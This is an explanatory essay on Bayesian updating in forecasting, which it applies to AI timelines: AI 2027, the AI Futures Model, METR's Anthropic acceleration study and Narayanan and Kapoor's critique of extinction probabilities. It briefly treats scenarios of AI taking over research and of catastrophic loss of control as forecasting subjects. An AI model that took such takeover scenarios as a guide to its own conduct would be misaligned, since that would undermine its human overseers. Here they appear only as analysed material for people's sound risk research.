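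Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer a way to reconcile findings of overreaction and underreaction. They noticed that experiments like Edwards's had almost always used fairly strong evidence. In their own experiment, 500 people started from even odds and saw signals of 16 strengths. People moved too little when a signal should have taken them from 50% to about 67% or more, and too far when it should have taken them to less than 60%. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

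The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. If S is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people on average behave as if it were:

perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

The exponent is below 1, so the curve pulls every signal towards a middling strength. The errors cancel where the correct answer is 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. This is what the formula implies for someone who starts at 50%:

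| Likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 51% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 56% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 75% | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 83% |

In the earlier example, the August result about the Riemann hypothesis had a likelihood ratio of 3. If the same curve holds for someone who starts at 20%, they would treat the ratio as about 2.6 and move to 39% instead of 43%. This error is small, and smaller than the likely error in the ratio itself. The curve is more worrying for people who read AI news every day. Most of what they read is weak evidence, such as an executive's hint or a two-point gain on a benchmark, and they will tend to update too much on each item.

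The problem persists when people have real money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues examined over 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and over 4 million daily prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news was only weakly informative. In the options market, this reversed about two weeks before a contract expired, when the news became more informative and prices moved too little. If forecasters behave like these traders, their estimates for 2035 will move too much. Practice helped, at least in the laboratory, where people misjudged both weak and strong signals less as the experiment went on.

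The same tendency to overreact to minor news and underreact to major news could explain two tournament results that seem to conflict. Most forecasters would have been more accurate if they had made larger revisions, which suggests underreaction. But Atanasov and colleagues also found that forecasts moved up and down more than their starting uncertainty could justify, which suggests overreaction. Only forecasters who made small revisions came close to the right amount of movement. Forecasters who entered slightly random numbers would also produce both results.

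### Bayes' rule in front of a jury

English judges have told lawyers to keep Bayes' rule away from jurors. In *R v Adams* (1996), the rape case against Denis Adams rested on a DNA match. The prosecution said that one man in 200 million would match by chance. But the victim had not picked Adams out at an identity parade and said he did not look like her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The defence called the statistician Peter Donnelly, who showed the jurors how to use Bayes' rule to combine all this evidence.

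Another statistician, Philip Dawid, later set out the calculation with illustrative figures:

- The prior odds of guilt are about 1 to 200,000, based on the number of local men of the right age.
- The victim's failure to identify Adams is nine times as likely if he is innocent, and the alibi is twice as likely. This lengthens the odds to 1 to 3.6 million.
- The DNA match multiplies the odds by 200 million, which gives about 55 to 1, or 98%.

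The defence argued that the chance of a coincidental match might be as high as one in 2 million. With that figure, the same calculation gives 36%. Few jurors would guess, without doing the arithmetic, that the choice between two such small probabilities could decide the case.

Adams was convicted, but the Court of Appeal quashed the verdict and ordered a retrial because the judge had not properly told the jurors what to do if they didn't want to use Bayes' theorem. The court also objected to the theorem itself, which it said drew jurors into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". It said jurors should apply common sense to the evidence as a whole, and that a formula that made them put a figure on each piece separately was too rigid. A second jury also heard about the theorem and convicted Adams. The court dismissed his appeal in 1997 and repeated its objection.

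A criminal trial has aims besides accuracy, so the ruling can't settle whether jurors or forecasters do better without the rule. But it does identify a real difficulty, which is that a person who can't follow the calculation can only accept or reject the expert's answer.

### Counting cases instead

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks much of the trouble comes from how people receive the numbers. He argues that percentages are hard to combine, whereas people find it natural to count cases. In 100 accidents like the one in the cab problem, blue cabs cause 15, and the witness correctly says "blue" in 12 of those. Green cabs cause the other 85, and the witness wrongly says "blue" in 17 of those. So the witness says "blue" 29 times and is right 12 times. Gigerenzer calls these counts natural frequencies. They are harder to misuse because they already include the base rate. The 17 mistakes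 outnumber the 12 correct calls only because there are so many green cabs.

In a 1995 experiment by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, students reasoned in line with Bayes' rule in 16% of problems that used percentages and 46% of those that used natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis of such experiments by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller improvement, from about 4% to 24%. Natural frequencies clearly help, but around three quarters of people in the meta-analysis still got the answer wrong when using them.

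Teaching people to convert probabilities into counts themselves may help more. In 2001 Gigerenzer and Peter Sedlmeier compared two short computer courses, one that taught this conversion and one that taught students to put probabilities into Bayes' rule. Students who learned the conversion did better straight afterwards and remembered more of the method weeks later.

Forecasters can use the same method for events that will happen only once, by imagining many possible futures. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 futures before the August result. In 20 of them, AI is on course to help solve a Prize Problem, and 6 of those 20 include a result like Claude's. In the other 80, AI is not on course, and 8 of those include such a result. The result therefore appears in 14 futures, and AI is on course in 6 of them, or 43%. The 20, the 6 and the 8 are still guesses, but writing the numbers down makes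 it hard to forget the 80 futures in which AI is not on course.

The English courts accept something very similar. In *R v Doheny and Adams*, also decided in 1996 but involving a different Adams, the Court of Appeal suggested that a judge explaining a DNA match could tell jurors that perhaps four or five men in the United Kingdom would match the sample and that the defendant is one of them. The jurors would then decide, on all the other evidence, whether they were sure he had left the sample.

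### Do AI models revise sensibly?

People can now ask a language model to do the updating for them. Models are good at arithmetic, but updating also requires judging how much a piece of news matters.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested how language models revise forecasts, using a benchmark called EvolveCast. They matched 203 Metaculus questions with news items to make 1,613 pairs. Each model gave its confidence before and after seeing the news item, and the researchers compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The models tended to move too little. Even the best matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. A model asked only for the direction, not probabilities, matched it almost 49% of the time.

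These results probably don't generalize well to the models people use today, because the tested models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison also favored the crowd, which had followed events since the question opened, while the model saw a single headline that may have deserved only a small revision. The limited information can't fully explain the results, though, because the two larger models did worse when they received the full series of news items.

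Other researchers have found models that update too much. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of seven open-weight models, found that larger ones could become too confident about a coin after a run of tosses. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searching for promising biochemical candidates inferred more from each new batch of data than a rational agent would. So it seems unsafe to assume that a model's updates are too small, or too large, and correct them all in the same direction.

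Filbry (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated within a conversation, but improved drastically once they could reason at length and run code. A forecaster who has already chosen a prior and likelihoods is therefore better off having the model calculate the posterior in code than asking for its impression.

However, applying Bayes' rule in code doesn't correct poor likelihood estimates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search. The researchers also had the model estimate likelihoods, then applied Bayes' rule to them exactly. The resulting forecasts were less accurate than when the model revised its probability by judgment.

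### The dispute over superforecasters

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten announced that AI superforecasters had arrived. These are mostly standard models inside software that guides them through a long research process. Scott Alexander asked one for the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 to produce an estimate of 7%. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

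The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* followed the same month. Several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before. By October, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 50, and a perfect one would score 100. Harford explains that someone would get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened. That score corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.138 for ordinary people.

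Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint was that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, so the AI systems were answering different questions from the people they had supposedly caught up with. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

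Good Judgment also pointed out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. This seriously limits the benchmark's comparison between AI and superforecasters, because frequent revision, which superforecasters are known for, was the best predictor of accurate final forecasts in the tournament.

Some entrants may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for questions from prediction platforms, and one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) tested the entrants with enough resolved market questions and found that 442 had scored worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Since that includes the superforecasters, the result counts more against the benchmark as a test of judgment than against AI.

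Good Judgment gives an example in which forecasting independently of the market helped. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no such signal, and they were right. An AI system that relies on market prices would have moved with the market. The company chose this example to support its own business, and one success can't show how often such restraint improves a forecast.

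Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, in which people and bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on December 1 that a team of ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, whereas the gap in the second quarter of 2025 was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

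In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, partly because they can solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. The Metaculus results alone make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to professional forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers.

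Many questions about AI policy are conditional. A legislator may want to know how the chance of an AI accident would change if a bill passed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. Both AI forecasters and human superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

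Harford also worries that people who only type in a question miss much of a forecast's value, which comes from the thinking that goes into it. This would be true even if the models were perfect. Forecasters could address this by writing down their own prior and likelihoods before they ask the model, and then looking for the input on which they and the model disagree.

Alexander has already found it hard to accept an AI forecast he disliked. In July he used two AI systems to forecast how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Many people in his movement are working towards such a treaty. The forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He called this an "uh oh" moment but did not give up hope, because he thought the question was probably outside the range where such systems are reliable.

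## The case for updating through a written model

Revising a forecast by judgment is manageable when a question has one main uncertainty. AI progress is harder to forecast because its causes affect one another. Better coding tools make researchers faster, faster research produces better tools, and both depend on how many chips a company can buy. Small changes also add up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5, each doubling takes about six weeks less, and the tenth arrives well over a year sooner. Modellers argue that nobody can keep track of all this in their head. They would rather write their assumptions into a model, change the inputs when new evidence arrives, and recalculate.

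The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, does this in public. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon outperforms people at nearly everything. The group's AI Futures Model estimates when several milestones will arrive. The first, which the group calls the Automated Coder, is the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

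*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists the inputs that Kokotajlo changed to reach his April 2026 median of mid-2028. He shortened the doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of new measurements. He also cut the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or roughly six months at the new pace. He made the second change because the Opus 4.6 model had impressed him, which is a judgment like any superforecaster's. But a reader who finds it too generous can restore the three-year requirement and see how the date changes.

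### A model with three inputs

By August the group had lost some faith in time horizons as the main input. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore gives most weight to a different quantity, the speedup that AI provides to software engineers at the leading companies. Before turning to the full model, it presents a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were:

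- a present speedup of 2x, meaning that engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it
- a doubling time of five months for the speedup minus 1
- a speedup of 20x at the point where the Automated Coder arrives.

The model subtracts 1 from the speedup because a speedup of 1x means AI is no help. AI's contribution is therefore 1 at 2x and 19 at 20x. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19 / 1), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take a little over 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026, the model reaches 20x in May 2028.

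Each input came from weak evidence. Kokotajlo took his rough lower bound for the present speedup, 1.04x, from a METR study that had found a speedup between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The high end was the 4x that Anthropic's staff had reported in April. The five-month doubling time was also a compromise. In Anthropic's surveys, the speedup had gone from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which is a doubling about every two months. Correcting for the Mythos model being above Anthropic's usual trend gave 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the pace was slower.

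Staff surveys are unreliable evidence. METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Consistent exaggeration would not affect the estimated doubling time, though. If employees always report three times AI's true contribution, the reported contribution still doubles at the same rate as the true one, so the trend is misleading only if the exaggeration grows.

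Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Input changed | New value | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Present speedup | 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Present speedup | 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Speedup at arrival | 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The 32x in the last row comes from the full model's median case. Using it instead of 20x makes the predicted date only about four months later, so the group didn't need to define the target speedup precisely. The present speedup matters much more. Two people who agree about everything else will predict dates twenty months apart if one believes METR's study and the other believes Anthropic's staff.

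### Three methods and three people

The full model lets the doublings speed up as AI takes over more of the work. It also has three routes to the Automated Coder: the coding speedup, time horizons, and revenue. For the revenue route, the group fitted a curve relating AI capabilities to the annual revenue of the leading AI company, then guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Each author chose their own inputs, weighted the three routes, and adjusted the result by judgment. All three forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

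| Author | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved his result only one month earlier, because actual progress had been about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a pace that would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which had put a similar milestone in December 2028 when his own median was 2030. By August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

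Kokotajlo was struck that his three routes had led to nearly the same date, and took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. How much confidence the agreement should add depends on how easily the routes could have disagreed. He had chosen the inputs for all three, with a fair idea of what answer he expected. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his inputs for the coding speedup.

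All three routes also feed into the same simulation of how computing power, staff and automation affect the pace of research, so an error there could shift all three dates together. Their agreement is some evidence that no single route contains a gross mistake, but very little evidence that the simulation is right. Kokotajlo's three routes agreed closely, while the three people using the model had medians more than two years apart, so the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of route.

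### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Work by METR soon provided a test of the simulation. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points before October 2025 to about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times the old rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near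 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

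Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's estimates into a number they could compare with their model. They concluded that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. A rough calculation gives almost the same figure. Growth of 1.9x is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which makes 1.72x.

This 1.7x is a much larger effect than the 2x coding speedup in the August model, because it applies to AI progress as a whole. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Progress comes partly from training compute and partly from better algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. But better algorithms also require experiments,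 which use compute too. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes a still larger speedup. Cotra's rough estimate for October was 10x.

Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had made the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, and even he gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. In August the group had judged that the world was running behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but if METR was right, the world was now five months ahead of it by this one measure.

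### Filtering simulated futures

The AI Futures Model draws a value for each uncertain input from a range that an author has chosen, simulates what follows, and repeats this many times. If 15% of the simulations reach a milestone by the end of 2027, the model's probability for that is 15%. Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings into account by keeping only the simulations in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress matched the estimate.

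This method is Bayes' rule in another form, which statisticians call conditioning on the evidence. Each simulation is a hypothesis about how AI will develop, and all start with the same small prior. The evidence has a likelihood of 1 in simulations that match it and 0 in those that don't, so multiplying prior by likelihood leaves the matching simulations unchanged and removes the rest. Dividing by the total then means calculating percentages among the simulations that remain.

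Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of 1,000 simulations reach some milestone by the end of 2027. In 35 of the 1,000, AI is speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026, and 30 of those 35 reach the milestone in time. Keeping only those 35 simulations raises the probability from 15% to 30 / 35, or 86%. The odds form gives the same answer. The speedup appears in 30 of the 150 simulations that reach the milestone (20%) and in 5 of the 850 that don't (0.59%), for a likelihood ratio of 34. Multiplying prior odds of 15:85 by 34 gives 6:1, or 86%.

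Filtering has an advantage over adjusting the date by hand because it updates every input at once. It keeps the simulations whose combination of inputs produces early acceleration, such as a high present speedup or AI that is good at choosing experiments, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide which input was responsible.

The milestone that Lifland and colleagues mainly tried to forecast in November was the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They compared the filtered model with several simpler calculations:

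| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

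Also requiring that AI had been speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026 made the filtered date later. Many of the simulations that reached 1.7x in November had been below 1.2x in May and were climbing very steeply, so the extra condition removed them.

The authors all now forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive at some point in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown; they did not simply adopt February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that what they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can outdo top human experts at virtually every mental task, would arrive before 2028.

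### What a surprise can mean

Using the filter means assuming that the model is sound and that the real world is one of its rare cases. When what happened had a probability below 4% under the model, the model or the measurement may be wrong instead.

A low probability doesn't discredit a model by itself. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has about a one in a million chance if the coin is fair, yet one such sequence always occurs. Surprise counts against a model only when some rival explanation made the evidence more probable. Forecasters can therefore treat the explanations as hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule to them. In this example, every number is invented except the 4%, which is the upper limit that Kokotajlo's forecast allowed:

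| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of METR's finding | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, rare future | 50% | 4% | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong model | 25% | 24% | 6% | 60% |
| Wrong measurement | 25% | 8% | 2% | 20% |

A forecaster who began by thinking the model and the measurement were probably both fine now puts 20% on both being fine and the future being a rare one, 60% on the model being wrong, and 20% on the measurement being wrong. Suppose the milestone from the filtering example has an 86% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 in the first case, 50% in the second, and 20% in the third. The overall probability is then 0.2 × 86% + 0.6 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 51%. Filtering alone would have given 86%.

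The November revision includes some of this reasoning. Lifland and colleagues call their model wrong and discuss possible reasons, including badly chosen inputs and flaws in its structure, but they describe the analysis as highly preliminary and reach no firm conclusion. These possible flaws weaken the case for February 2027, because the surviving simulations come from the far edge of the ranges they had chosen, where they had the least reason to check that the model behaved sensibly. The simpler calculations depend less on the model's structure, and most of them still give dates in 2027.

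### If the model is wrong

A forecaster who knows only that the model is wrong can't tell which way to move the forecast. If the model's only error was underestimating how much AI helps researchers, the correct dates are earlier than those forecast in August. But another error could cancel much of that shift.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, rebuilt the November model with one main change. The original treats research taste as a single skill that improves quickly. The new version splits it in two. One part is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at full scale, which an AI can practise because the answer soon comes back. The other is judging whether a better test score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both parts improve at the rate in the original model, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves at a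 sixth of that rate, it arrives in February 2029.

METR's findings can't show which version is right. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where both versions allow fast progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a related objection about the later milestones. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that this will quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else, since that may require data from outside the laboratory. METR did not study that step, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about it. The objection weakens the case for the 35% to 65% forecast but has little bearing on the one for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

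### If the measurement is wrong

The 1.7x combines two estimates, the acceleration and AI's share of it, and either could be too high.

METR got an acceleration of 1.4x instead of 1.9x when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 1.4x is right and AI's share is still 80%, AI is speeding up progress by about 1.3x.

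The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the points well. This is consistent with METR's argument that a jump isn't the whole explanation, because growth also speeds up. But forecasts for 2027 should not assume that a one-off jump from using a larger model will happen every year.

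AI's share is the weaker estimate, since METR calls it a guess. Benchmark progress can speed up for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tadepalli suspects another cause, the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. METR ruled out training compute but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and doubling the growth rate of that compute would by itself speed up progress by 1.24x, according to a model of Greenblatt's.

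Tadepalli also finds the implied speedup of researchers hard to believe. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff had reported speedups of up to 12x. Even 7x would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3x, and an acceleration of overall progress of 1.10x to 1.12x. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's researchers work at a different company and were comparing two AI models instead of AI with no AI. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. Still, OpenAI's researchers had to think about what they would trade for the speedup, which makes their answers more believable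 than the Slack polls.

A filter can allow for doubts like these by giving simulations partial weight, so that one with a speedup of 1.4x counts for less than one with 1.7x but is not discarded. Since more than 96% of Kokotajlo's simulations were below 1.7x, even modest weights on them would move the dates back towards his August forecast.

Forecasters who doubt AI's share still need to update. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If Anthropic's progress has really doubled in speed, at least one link must be stronger than Davidson had thought, unless hiring or growth in computing power for experiments also sped up. Someone who denies that AI provided much extra labour therefore has to conclude that research effort produces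 more progress than they had believed. That also makes it more likely that progress will keep accelerating once AI does the research. Davidson updates strongly towards earlier automation of AI research and moderately towards runaway acceleration after that, and is less confident of the second than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

The filtered model's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027, which means that half the remaining simulations have one by then. If none exists by March 2027, the same filtering rule will require the group to discard about half of the simulations it kept in November, and the rest will all have later dates.

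## The case against putting probabilities on AI's future

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, whether those estimates come from explicit calculation, judgment or simulation. They made this case in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to one-off events, or to forecasting human extinction as an academic exercise.

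### Three possible grounds for a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before taking the number seriously. They think a forecaster can try to convince a doubter in only three ways.

One way to justify a probability is to point to past frequencies. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

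A forecaster can also rely on a theory, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while physics and data from nuclear tests show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than the asteroid theory, and even if it were true, it would have no bearing on loss of control.

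That leaves subjective judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants' written reasons included the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it gives forecasters any special insight. A careful forecaster must also allow for the chance that their model is wrong, and they can't get that figure from the model itself.

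People often trust a forecaster with a good record even when the forecaster gives no explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show who is good at estimating very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion questions for Brier scores to show reliably which forecaster is better. Their forecasts differ only slightly, and only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, so luck on the other questions hides the difference.

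The trillion figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical except on the rare events, and the luck would cancel out. Roughly 800 questions about events with a chance below 1% would then usually be enough to tell them apart, because the first forecaster would expect about four of the events to happen and the second about eight. Finding 800 settled questions that resemble human extinction from AI would be harder.

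### Grounds a government can defend

A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, unlike a person who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the open release of AI models, it would have to justify the loss to the companies and researchers who use them, and it could not do so with an unexplained probability of 3%.

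Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials interpret probability estimates as forecasters intend. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call people optimists only if their estimates were about a thousand times lower.

One reader of the essay also objected that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, not just how large the risk is. If astronomers were certain they could deflect any asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme for that reason.

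### What they hold now

AI has advanced a great deal since 2024. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it a transformative technology whose capabilities will probably keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. However, they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They want resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, to become central to managing AI's risks.

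Kapoor and colleagues try to reduce the uncertainty by measuring more. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their new research organisation, STABL, plans to keep giving AI agents long, messy projects, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues describe their approach as informed by their "worldview and priors about AI progress", so they evidently have starting beliefs, as any forecaster does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had not tried to quantify theirs.

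### Why the estimates vary so widely

Estimates can range far more widely than in the XPT. In one survey, AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries to explain how informed people can disagree by so much.

The most striking evidence is that people's estimates can change enormously with the wording of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of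 600,000, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. At least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. titotal suspects that people anchored on whatever numbers the question brought to mind.

Even plentiful data help less than one might hope. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the death tolls follow a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. But the recorded death tolls span three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more, so a very slight deviation from the pattern could make the answer a thousand times smaller. AI has caused too few deaths for even this calculation, and the worry is about systems that don't exist yet.

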